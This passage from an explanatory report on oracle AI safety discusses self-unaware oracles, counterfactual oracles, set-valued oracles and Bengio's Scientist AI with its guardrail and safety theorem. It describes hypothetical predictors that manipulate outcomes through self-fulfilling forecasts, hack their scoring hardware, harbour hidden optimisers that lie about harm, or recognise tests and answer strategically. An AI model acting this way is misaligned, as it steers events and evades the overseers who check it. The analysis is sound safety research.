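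This weakens Finnveden's argument in one respect. An oracle that keeps forecasting the same shop can reach 0.4 through repeated correction, without representing its own influence. But if every question is new, it can't rely on past corrections. It has to work out how people will respond to each answer, and a self-model would help with that.

Finnveden conceded to Maxwell that the argument doesn't apply if predictions never affect the training data. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes recommended postdictive learning, in which the system guesses data that were fixed before it guesses. GPT-3 learned this way. The words it guessed were probably years old, so its guesses couldn't change them.

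People can still undo this protection by acting on the system's guesses. Byrnes imagined people secretly watching a system's guesses about share prices and acting on them. When the system guessed that a price would fall, the price often rose instead, while its guesses that a price would rise usually turned out to be right. The system would gradually stop guessing that any price would fall. Developers who want to rule out Finnveden's selection pressure therefore have to control what people do with the system during training, as well as which files it is trained on.

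### What historical data leave open

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, January 2023) describes a difficulty that remains even if developers manage this and train only on historical data. Historical data contain no case in which the oracle's answer changed the outcome, so the oracle can't learn from them how to handle one. Several kinds of oracle fit the data equally well but behave differently once people start using them.

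Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses a prediction without considering the effects of making it, and "consequence-aware" if it does consider them. Self-unawareness is one way to make an oracle consequence-blind, since an oracle that doesn't know it exists can't weigh the effects of its own answers. In principle, an oracle could also know that it has effects and ignore them.

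The shop shows how far apart the candidates can be. In the old records, no shop's fate depended on the oracle's forecast, so three different oracles could give identical probabilities for every shop in them. They would give different answers about a shop whose customers read the forecast:

| How the oracle chooses its forecast | Forecast | Real chance of closure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
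| Predicts what would happen with no forecast | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Allows for the reaction and reports what it then believes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Picks whichever forecast will score best | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Only the first of these is consequence-blind. Its forecast is wrong, but it isn't chosen to influence events. The penalties can't affect training on historical data because they arise only after people start reading the forecasts.

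Hudson and Treutlein also consider oracles that look beyond the current question. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all its predictions does best if people ask it a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total inaccuracy does best if people stop asking. Either could shape its answers to bring this about, and in training both would look like an oracle that considers each question separately.

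They think the safest oracle would be one that ignores both the causal and the "acausal" impact of its predictions. An oracle's answer has acausal impact if it is evidence about what copies of the oracle will answer, even though it doesn't cause their answers. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to structure training to make it more likely. They are somewhat more hopeful about "myopia", which means considering each prediction in isolation. They think myopia might well be the default result of many training procedures, but they don't know how to make it more likely either.

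Hudson and Treutlein considered Byrnes's route. They preferred an oracle that is unaware of its own existence to one that knows what it is and answers questions about a hypothetical world, but they expected the unaware oracle to be much harder to build. Developers would need either strong interpretability tools (methods for working out what the inside of a network represents) to find and remove the oracle's conception of itself, or training data censored so thoroughly that the system could never infer its own existence. Hudson and Treutlein warned that a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough of a clue.

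Underspecification is no reason to expect the worst oracle in the table either. Something other than the data has to determine which candidate training produces, and Hudson and Treutlein suggest that simplicity might favour honest reporting. An oracle that reports its beliefs and one that maximises its score both have to estimate probabilities. The score-maximiser then also has to calculate what to report, which never improves its score on historical data.

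That argument is compatible with Hubinger's. If both are right, the oracle would know what it is and honestly report what it believes. It might be safe, but it wouldn't be the self-unaware oracle that Byrnes proposed.

### Unknown or impossible

None of these arguments proves that a self-unaware oracle is impossible. Hubinger and Finnveden describe pressures in training that a designer might find a way to counteract. Hudson and Treutlein show that historical data don't single out a safe oracle, but some further constraint on the model might.

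The participant who wanted to eliminate feedback loops came closest to claiming impossibility. He thought it seemed theoretically impossible to give a system that is part of the world information it has not influenced. This goes too far, because an oracle that engineers switch on today can't have influenced a newspaper from 1950. Still, a system could learn a lot about calculating machines from old newspapers, so restricting it to information it hasn't influenced wouldn't guarantee that it lacks self-knowledge.

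The weaker claim, that nobody knows how to build the oracle, has better support. The options Byrnes listed in August 2019 are evidence for it. Hudson and Treutlein knew of no reliable way to build consequence-blind oracles in January 2023. This suggests that little had changed, because a reliable method for building self-unaware oracles would also have produced consequence-blind ones.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that a certain kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that a safety filter checks the answers. This possibility result concerns a different property from self-unawareness. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but they try to ensure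 that it has no stake in those effects. In the formula from the start of this report, they are trying to raise b, the chance that an oracle is safe without being self-unaware. Their result doesn't change q, the chance of achieving self-unawareness.

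## The case that ignorance is unnecessary

A pollster may know that published polls change how people vote and still publish whatever figure her survey produced, without asking which figure would help her side. If an oracle could be like that, its makers would need to control how it chooses its answers, but they wouldn't need to keep it ignorant of itself.

The participant who saw Byrnes's design as a way to avoid building an agent had made much the same point in the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. In this participant's view, a system that tries out possible answers in its world-model and picks the one with the best predicted result is an agent, whether or not it knows which computer it runs on. Byrnes found this very reasonable, but he was unsure what would happen when a model-builder included itself in its models. He also wanted a property that people could verify, which is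 why type checking appealed to him.

### Training that looks backwards

Within weeks Byrnes had moved most of the way to the participant's view. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* lists conditions under which he thought an oracle would be safe, and none of them limits what the system may know about itself. The oracle only answers questions, and the questions concern a world without artificial general intelligence. Developers fix the training data and its order before training begins, and stop all learning before anyone asks a question. The oracle can't request more data or run simulations. People get answers through the same fill-in-the-gap interface it trained on.

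He wanted to rule out a system that threatens people, or hacks its computer, to get files containing only zeros, which are easy to predict. He argued that gradient descent wouldn't produce such a system because, after a bad guess, it changes the model so that the model would have been more likely to get that particular guess right. A plan to get easier files later wouldn't have improved that guess. If the model developed such a plan by chance, further training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it.

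A reply in the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022) distinguishes two ways to measure a predictor's error. Let m be the predictor that people currently use, so the data come from a world that has reacted to m. Training selects for a predictor μ with a low Lₘ(μ), its average error on those data. The worrying kind of predictor has a low L_μ(μ), its average error on data from a world that had reacted to μ instead. Minimising L_μ(μ) is much harder because it requires reasoning about how μ would change the world.

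The shop whose customers read the forecast shows the difference. If the oracle publishes p, the shop's chance of closing is 0.2 + p/2. Suppose the current oracle publishes 0.4, so that 40 per cent of such shops close. Scored on those records, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24, and a forecast of 0 has a penalty of 0.4. If customers had read a forecast of 0 instead, only 20 per cent of the shops would have closed, and the penalty would have been 0.2, lower than both. But the records come from shops whose customers read 0.4, so training on them moves the oracle away from 0.

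Thirteen days later, Byrnes was less confident. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he pointed out that a good predictor has to think further ahead than the next item. Predicting the next frame of a television broadcast is easier if the system detects that a commercial break is starting, which is also a prediction about the next few minutes. Suppose the system rates answer X as likely, then predicts that X would lead people to feed it data Y, which it had rated as improbable. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, it has chosen its answer partly because of the answer's consequences. People make the same mistake when they decide that something can't happen because its consequences would be bizarre.

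A commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage manipulative answers, because they make the immediate guess worse whatever data follow. Byrnes thought such answers could still arise as a side effect of the same search for patterns that might lead a system to learn about itself. By 2021 he regarded this as one of many reasoning errors, which he expected a system to stop making as it developed. He also concluded that a system could model the effects of its own output without being an agent, provided that it did nothing with the information.

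### Reasons inside and outside the program

In June 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that his "first and biggest mistake" had been to use the term "self-awareness" at all. He replaced it with a distinction based on why each step of a computation happens. An algorithm does only "within-universe processing" if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Otherwise it does "4th-wall-breaking processing". The effects inside an algorithm would be the same if it ran encrypted in a sealed bunker on the ocean floor.

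Every real computation affects the outside world, if only because processors give off heat. These effects matter here only if they help explain why the computation happened. Byrnes used the analogy of a butterfly in Mexico whose wingbeat causes a tornado in Kansas. The tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

A robot can fail this test without knowing anything about itself. Under simple reinforcement learning, it makes a random movement, receives a reward and repeats the movement. The first movement's effect on the world causes the repetition, even if the robot has no model of the world. A simulated robot running the same algorithm passes, because everything it affects is inside the program.

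A system can also learn about itself and still pass the test. Byrnes imagined a learner that watches a film frame by frame. After each frame, the trainers add the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computed while processing that frame, to what it must guess next. The learner would probably pick up some simple patterns in its own activity and keep failing to predict the rest. It would have the sort of record from which a learner could discover that it is machine M. It would still pass as long as it treated the activations as more data to guess, but it would fail if it processed one frame differently to make its activations easier to guess at the next.

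The training method affects which of these happens. If the correction for a wrong guess also adjusts how the network processed the previous frame, training will reward predictable activations. To avoid that, the trainers have to treat activations as fixed once they have occurred.

Postdictive learning, the first precaution on Byrnes's list, applies the same principle to all the data. For example, someone opens a package expecting a book and finds a screwdriver. Light from the screwdriver reached the eye before the brain registered the surprise, so the guess can't affect the answer. A true prediction is made earlier, when it could still influence the outcome. A passenger might predict at 8:00 that the train will arrive before 9:00. When it arrives at 9:15, he goes back over what he knew at 8:00 and works out how he should have reasoned. Byrnes thought that people seldom learn from true predictions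 in this way and that postdictive learning is the default for both brains and machines.

His second precaution is to train with backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks, rather than trial and error. Trial and error changes a setting, runs the program and keeps the change if the score improves. Backpropagation uses the program's own equations to work out how each setting contributed to the error. Suppose some settings happen to trigger row-hammering, the memory fault described earlier, and the fault overwrites the recorded error with a zero. Trial and error would keep those settings and refine them. Backpropagation uses the error as the equations define it, not as the faulty machine records it, so it has no tendency to seek out the fault.

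Both precautions remove rewards for influencing the world. Hubinger's objection is that training may find a deceptive model because it is simple, and such a model could form without those rewards. Byrnes had what he called a low-confidence hunch that the right kind of training produces only within-universe processing. He was much surer that a model confined to such processing isn't dangerous. It won't seize computing power or resist being switched off, because it takes none of its steps in order to bring about such a result.

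Hubinger asked whether a step has a reason unrelated to the outside world if it is there because it belongs to the simplest solution to the training problem. If so, a model made entirely of such steps could satisfy the definition and still do terrible things. Byrnes answered that one fact can have two explanations. A setting might equal 1.2345 because the best-scoring model has that value there, and also because that value helps to exploit a memory fault. The second explanation alone would mean that the model doesn't satisfy the definition.

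This answer defends the second claim by relying entirely on the first, so the two of them returned to their disagreement over whether the simplest predictor would be deceptive. Byrnes also raised the problem that a predictor that models people in detail might model someone who believes he lives in a simulation and tries to break out of it. In working out what that person would do, the predictor might carry out the attempt. He was mildly optimistic that developers could deal with this.

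By this time Byrnes had stopped trying to build a pure oracle. He now thought that general intelligence probably requires reinforcement learning, and he saw the predictor as one part of a larger agent. Proving the predictor harmless would be an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the agent was safe, and he expected the agent to be dangerous by default.

### Hiding some of the answers

The counterfactual oracle is older than Byrnes's proposal and is designed for a much more dangerous machine. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that it has at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. They then set the rewards so that the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer.

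As in the version described earlier, the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The paper's name for this is an "erasure", which happens with some small probability. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. Whenever people do get to read the answer, the oracle has already shut down. The reward is therefore

R = I × S,

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for accuracy. The score has to be a proper scoring rule, one that an oracle maximises by reporting the true expected value. Since only erasures pay, the best answer is the expected value given that nobody reads it.

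For the shop, let the chance of an erasure be 1 in 100, and let S be 1 minus the squared error. In an erasure no customer sees the forecast, so the chance of closure is 0.2, and a forecast of p earns on average

0.01 × (1 − 0.2(1 − p)² − 0.8p²).

This is highest at p = 0.2, where it is 0.0084. Forecasts of 0 and 0.4 both earn 0.0080. The formula no longer includes the customers' reaction, which was the p/2 in the earlier one. Even if the oracle knows exactly who reads its forecasts, how they react and that it wrote them, that knowledge cannot raise its reward.

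Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company had a set profit if nobody saw the forecast. If people did see it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network was trained only on forecasts that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero, while its error on published forecasts did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, but nothing in the training led the network to it. The experiment confirms that this reward trains a network to predict what happens when its forecast stays hidden. A network this small could not scheme, so the experiment can't show that a capable system would learn the same thing.

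The design doesn't depend on rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that a plain sequence predictor could remain counterfactual without a utility function. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

The original design depends on what people do after an erasure. They still want to know whether the shop will close, so they are tempted to ask another oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, it predicts a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Hudson and Treutlein think operators would probably ask anyway, perhaps in different words, and the outcome used for training would then come from a world in which people had read almost the same forecast.

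Even disciplined operators can't control what other companies do. Suppose two companies each use their own counterfactual oracle to publish a forecast for the shop, and customers read whichever forecast isn't hidden. If the second oracle forecasts 0.2, the first should forecast 0.3, because customers will react to the 0.2. The second should then forecast 0.35, the first 0.375, and so on towards 0.4. Each oracle leaves out its own influence, but their forecasts still converge on the fixed point that hiding the answers was supposed to avoid. The nervous bank had two such points, and the forecasts of a pair of oracles could converge on either.

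A commenter on a post by Wei Dai pointed out that the problem arises when developers don't coordinate on the same random numbers. If they did, all the oracles could hide their answers at the same time. A thorough fix would have each oracle predict a world where oracles can't exist, but Hudson and Treutlein knew of no way to train for that, because no real question is ever answered in such a world.

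### A rule that leaves no choice

Hiding answers keeps the oracle from benefiting from its influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* leaves the influence in place and proposes a way to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. People may act on the whole set or any part of it, and the resulting probability of the event must lie within the set. The oracle must report the smallest set that meets this condition.

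For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the answer is a range. One end is the probability if the oracle says nothing, and the other is the figure people would reach by asking a single-number oracle repeatedly until its answer stopped changing. For the shop, these are 0.2 and 0.4. If customers act on any figure in the range, the real chance of closure also falls in the range.

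This design needs the knowledge that Byrnes wanted to remove. The oracle must estimate what would happen if it gave each possible answer "to this very question". Its safety comes from a rule, fixed in advance, that determines the answer from those estimates. But trainers still have to get a network to make the estimates honestly and follow the rule, and they can't easily reward accurate sets, because proper scoring rules work poorly for sets.

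### Building and checking indifference

Bengio and colleagues also aim to make their predictor, Scientist AI, indifferent to outcomes. Developers have a better idea of how to aim for indifference than for self-unawareness. They can already use postdictive data, backpropagation and hidden answers, each of which removes a reward for steering events, but they have no comparable way to remove the pressures towards a self-model.

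However, a procedure that doesn't reward steering can still produce a system that steers. Dai (2019) shows how much this matters for the counterfactual oracle in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which restates the design as ordinary supervised learning in which trainers choose at random, after each answer, whether to hide it and learn from it. Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who says that if the oracle can't predict the choice, it can't behave well in training and badly in use, because it can't tell which is which.

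This improves on historical data, which contain no case where an answer could have mattered, but its protection is statistical. If 1 in 100 answers is erased, a manipulative answer reaches its readers 99 times out of 100. Training would eventually correct a habit of manipulation, but might come too late to prevent a single disastrous answer.

Alex Turner, commenting on the post, pointed out another gap. The oracle might find a way to interfere with the physical machine that computes its score. Dai at first thought the solution was a model that tries to match the true outcome instead of the recorded score, but that model could also succeed by changing the outcome. Dai concluded that the trainers need a model that minimises its error as if it had no influence on the right answer, even if it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could be made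 to converge on it.

Hubinger added in the same thread that a model might optimize for its later scores as well as the current one, because training can find such models more easily. Dai doubted that gradient descent would produce such a model, since it should keep reducing any weight on later questions that lowers accuracy on the present one. Neither could inspect a trained model to see who was right. Hudson and Treutlein wrote in 2023 that existing methods could neither guarantee nor evaluate myopia, which means considering each prediction alone.

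*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a stream is not an agent, because it would stay as it is whatever the water did. A developer could try using this definition as a test on the shop, comparing an oracle's forecasts when customers react with its forecasts when they don't. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.2 both times. The oracle that picks the best-scoring forecast moves from 0 to 0.2, so the test detects it. But an oracle that honestly allows for the reaction also moves, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the facts have changed while its rule has stayed the same. Somebody who sees only the answers can tell these last two oracles apart if they know what the honest answer would have been, but nobody knows that for a question worth asking an oracle.

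An oracle that knows what it is may also recognise the test and answer accordingly, which a self-unaware one couldn't do. Self-unawareness would be useful here even to someone who cares only about indifference. Proving that an oracle is ignorant of itself would also prove that it is consequence-blind.

The case that ignorance is unnecessary therefore replaces the feasibility premise with another one, that people can build an indifferent oracle and tell that they have done so. In the formula for an oracle's overall chance of safety, b is the chance that an oracle with self-knowledge is safe. Suppose such an oracle is safe with probability 0.95 if it is indifferent and 0.1 if it isn't, and let r be the chance that its builders achieve indifference (the numbers are again invented). Then

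b = 0.95r + 0.1(1 − r).

If b is 0.9, it hardly matters whether anyone can build a self-unaware oracle. But b is that high only if the builders achieve indifference about 94 times in 100. If they achieve it 24 times in 100, b is 0.3, and the doubt about Byrnes's original design matters as much as it did before.

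## Scientist AI, a predictor given no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, leads the most developed attempt to build an indifferent predictor. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to work on it. He calls the system Scientist AI because he wants it to explain the world as a theoretical scientist does, without trying to change it. The research plan he and his colleagues published in February 2025 describes a system that has no knowledge of its own situation, but in their formal safety argument of July 2026, the system forecasts the effects of its own answers.

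### From ignorance to disinterest

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They wrote that the system has "no situational awareness and no persistent goals". Situational awareness means knowing what one is and what circumstances one is in.

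Scientist AI's designers thought that an AI gains knowledge of itself when it is an agent that can observe its surroundings, remember what it is pursuing and reason about both. Scientist AI keeps no memory from one question to the next, so the same question always gets the same answer. As a further precaution, people would leave the AI out of their questions, or tell it to assume that it is cut off from the world.

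This is weaker protection than Byrnes wanted, because clearing the memory wouldn't remove a self-model that had formed during training.

Bengio and colleagues described several ways in which agency might still emerge from the design. An oracle that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A purely accurate oracle might face several self-fulfilling predictions and in effect choose between them. A hidden agent might infer its situation from clues in a question. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and reporting the results.

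A hidden aim could also determine the system's answers to questions that assume something impossible. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, so if the assumed condition has probability zero, the calculation is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the training objective. The plan's own precaution could create such a question, because telling the system to assume that it has no influence could contradict its data.

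They also considered theories that explain the data but contain a hidden agenda. An agenda that adds 10 bits to a theory divides the theory's starting probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a detailed agenda would reduce it far more. Planning would also use computing power that the network needs for prediction. They called for more research on the problem. Their argument assumes that an agenda makes a model longer, which Hubinger disputed.

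In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues no longer rely on the predictor's ignorance. They require it to correctly predict the effects of its own predictions, and they call it "disinterested", meaning that its training gives it no stake in those effects.

| | 2025 plan | 2026 safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | No situational awareness | Forecasts the effects of its own released answers |
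| Self-fulfilling answers | People ask about a world that the answer can't influence | Outside code asks what each possible answer would cause, then chooses |
| Memory between questions | None, to prevent situational awareness and hidden goals | None, as an extra precaution |
| Main ground for safety | No goals and few ways to act | Training doesn't reward effects, and dangerous predictors are rare |

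The change is smaller than it looks in the table. The 2025 plan already used a second copy of Scientist AI to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. If both copies had the same training, the first also had the knowledge to make that judgement, and only the wording of its question kept that knowledge out of its answer. The newer approach was taking shape by November 2025, when *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) described a model that forecasts the future assuming that people have deployed a particular predictor. The paper adds that training must not reward effects, whether they are real or only anticipated by the system.

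The 2026 predictor isn't self-unaware by Byrnes's definition, since its world-model has a special class of variables for its own released answers. It might still have no notion that it produces them, but the safety argument doesn't depend on that. The change is only weak evidence against the feasibility premise, because Bengio and his colleagues don't report trying and failing to keep a system ignorant of itself.

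### How the 2026 design works

The first step is to turn documents into statements that are certainly true. If the Flat Earth Society claimed on a web page in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the Society made this claim that year. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a "communication act". They reserve a separate, factual wording for measurements, proofs, the outputs of computer programs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

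Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitating people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that language models inherit human drives such as self-preservation because they learn to write what a person would write. Scientist AI instead has to explain why the person wrote it. Whenever somebody claims x, a component called the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. Users can then ask whether x is true instead of what somebody would say about it.

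Suppose someone posts that a shop is deep in debt (the figures are invented). Before seeing the post, the system puts the probability of debt at 0.3. It thinks the post would appear with probability 0.6 if the shop were in debt and 0.2 if it weren't. Its new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

If fifty people then copy the post without checking it, the estimate should hardly move, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. An imitator, however, would become more likely to repeat the claim.

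The second step is to do this for all the records together. The result is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a prior. The prior is a set of starting probabilities, which here favours short explanations. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so the trainers adjust a neural network to approximate it while the dataset stays fixed. Their objective measures how much the network's probabilities differ from the posterior and reaches zero only if the two agree on every question.

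Each properly posed question then has one right answer, which does not depend on the effects of giving it. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest, though it can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

The third requirement, consequence-invariant training, forbids trainers to reward, rank or select a predictor for what its released answers cause, or for what anyone expects them to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out the seemingly more harmless practice of releasing several versions for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. In the example of the shop whose customers react to its forecast, this selection would favour the false forecast of 0. Developers may still record what happened and include it in the dataset for a later training run.

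One way to meet the requirement is to split the objective in two. The first part learns explanations from past data, and the second works out what they imply about the future. A block between the parts keeps forecast errors from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this design satisfies their formal definition.

That definition uses symmetry. It swaps futures that the prior treats as equally likely and requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves left or right at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that pulls the counter towards +5 from every position has a mirror image that pulls it towards −5. The two behave differently, so neither is invariant. A predictor that pulls the counter towards 0 is its own mirror image, so the definition doesn't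 exclude it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper proves that the exact posterior is invariant, but concedes that outsiders would struggle to establish from a system's behaviour that its training was invariant. Byrnes had pursued the same indifference to outcomes by asking why each step of a computation happens.

In the fourth step, the predictor treats its own answers as interventions. If a stranger hears that a well-informed oracle has forecast a 0.9 chance that a shop will close, he has reason to think the shop was already in trouble. If he invents the figure and publishes it himself, he learns nothing about the shop's past, but customers may still stay away. The predictor has to reason about its answers as it would about the invented figure. For the shop in the earlier example, it would have to estimate how likely closure is after each figure it might publish.

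To teach this, trainers could set up small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the dataset. Hudson and Treutlein found that historical data lacks cases of this kind. The small cases wouldn't show how the network behaves when the stakes are much higher, though.

Finally, ordinary code outside the network, called the "scaffold", selects what to release. It searches for an answer that will still be correct after people have reacted to it. In a check called the "guardrail", it then uses the same predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it gives no answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it raises the odds of harm by too large a factor.

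For example, suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. If an answer raises the predicted chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.004, the guardrail blocks it. If the answer raises the chance only to 0.0015, people see it. But if ten such answers each raise the odds by half and their effects multiply, the odds rise about 58-fold and the chance of harm reaches about 0.055. Developers therefore need a second limit that covers the whole period of use. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which it may not be when a doctor needs one in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases for separate analysis.

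### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimates harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm above the limit set for the whole period of use. They judge this by the posterior rather than by what would really happen, so a predictor doesn't count as dangerous for causing a harm that the data give no reason to expect.

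Their main theorem says that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is defined over all the networks that could exist before training, weighted by how likely random initialisation is to produce them. These networks are sorted into narrow bands by their distance from the posterior, and R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the fraction of dangerous networks within each band.

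Suppose there are only three bands, in which 2, 5 and 1 out of every billion networks are dangerous before training. R_shell is the largest of these fractions, 5 in a billion. If training never multiplies the fraction in a band by more than 100, the fraction can't exceed 500 in a billion, or 1 in 2 million, whichever band the trained predictor ends up in. The proof is essentially this calculation. If training can multiply the fraction by 200 million, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

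The authors prove the inequality, but they assume that a finite C_bad exists, and the theorem is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small. They argue informally that both factors should be small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also assume that releases guided by the exact posterior would stay within the limit for the whole period of use. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this, as the ten answers in the example show.

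They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of the networks in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

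In practice, errors inside a network can have a common cause. If one network in a million has learned that gradual harm doesn't count as harm, that single mistake could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. The fraction of dangerous networks would then be at least one in a million, vastly larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper allows for this possibility in an appendix, which notes that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the objective barely penalises.

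The rarity of harmful behaviour before training also offers little protection by itself. Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go in his November 2025 talk. If only 1 per cent of moves are good and a player needs 100 good ones to win, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet training produces programs that win, because it rewards winning. Bengio argues that consequence-invariant training gives no such reward for causing harm.

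This removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be large. It doesn't rule out the mechanism that Hubinger proposed, in which training favours a dangerous model because the model is simple. The appendix treats this kind of indirect favouritism as a separate quantity. For each band, it limits the dangerous fraction to

e^(K + M + N − S).

Here S measures how rare each harmful pattern is, N accounts for how many there are, and M for any bias towards them at initialisation. K measures how well the signals that guide training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous networks. With invented values of S = 50, M = N = 5 and K = 10, the limit is e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Raising K to 40 raises the limit to 1. Bengio and colleagues expect K to stay small, but they haven't measured it for any trained network.

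Bengio was more confident before the paper came out, when he told 80,000 Hours that adding noise to training, together with other conditions, could secure the guarantees. In the paper, he and his colleagues say only that noise may reduce C_bad and that the effect needs theoretical and empirical study.

A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, so it would be safe if the posterior is. The main theorem is needed because any predictor in actual use will have had only finite training, and might be dangerous before it gets close enough to the posterior.

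### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

An inner optimiser, a goal-pursuing process that nobody specified, might form inside the predictor and could answer ordinary questions correctly while giving false answers about harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because serious harm would still require many coordinated errors and their objective penalises each one. They also need questions about harm to make up a meaningful share of the training.

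The penalty could still be slight. If 1 per cent of training questions concern harm and the inner optimiser answers one in 10,000 of those falsely, it gives one false answer per million training questions, which could easily go unnoticed among the network's ordinary mistakes. The reply therefore depends mostly on dangerous predictors being rare and on training not favouring them.

A predictor may also contain beliefs that never reach its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting them "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI has to state its explanations in sentences, give each sentence a probability and keep those probabilities consistent. If it justifies a false answer with a plausible story, the story should conflict with its other statements. Its designers accept that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in sentences.

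Bengio argued that safety needs only a partial solution. With enough data and computing power, he expects the system to be reliable when it is confident, even if it sometimes fails to reveal what it knows. The guardrail can treat "I don't know" as a reason to withhold an answer, so the dangerous case is a confident and false "this is safe". When an audience member asked which part of the programme would be hardest, he said that the meanings of the system's explanatory sentences might drift, so that "this is safe" would no longer mean what its readers think it means. He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested testing for it.

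Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different problem, because more than one forecast for the bank could be correct. Bengio and colleagues reply that each question about what a given forecast would cause still has only one right answer. The scaffold then chooses between the forecasts by a published rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. Somebody still decides whether the bank survives, but that decision is now written in code that people can read. If no forecast would remain correct after publication, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest.

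### Sorting claims from facts

All of this depends on a reliable way to separate claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues describe what that step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could label whole sources instead of individual sentences. For example, they could treat a database of checked proofs as factual and everything on a news site as claims. He thought a small percentage of errors would make little difference.

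It is harder to know whether the factual form will keep its meaning outside mathematics and science. The system would see many proofs and program outputs in that form, but almost everything it reads about politics or psychology would be a claim. The paper argues that the predictor would still get practice with factual statements on every subject, because the Explainer must consider whether each claim is true. It also argues that facts should explain the data better than a mass of unrelated opinions would. The paper treats these as assumptions to test, for example by checking whether the system gives the same probability to a statement and its translation.

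If the labelling fails, the predictor might go back to reporting what people tend to say, even without a hidden goal. The guardrail would then reflect popular opinion about what is harmful. The safety theorem covers such errors only if they add up to one of the harms the designers have specified, and only if predictors that make them are as rare as the authors hope.

### Critics and experiments

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, raises philosophical difficulties with the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 version largely avoids this objection by letting the predictor forecast its own effects. The post's other objections still apply. If someone asks how to cure cancer, an honest answer might be to build an AI agent that will find a cure. People who followed that advice would have built a dangerous agent, even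 though the predictor had no stake in the outcome. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such an answer, but it can do so only if the predictor identifies the danger.
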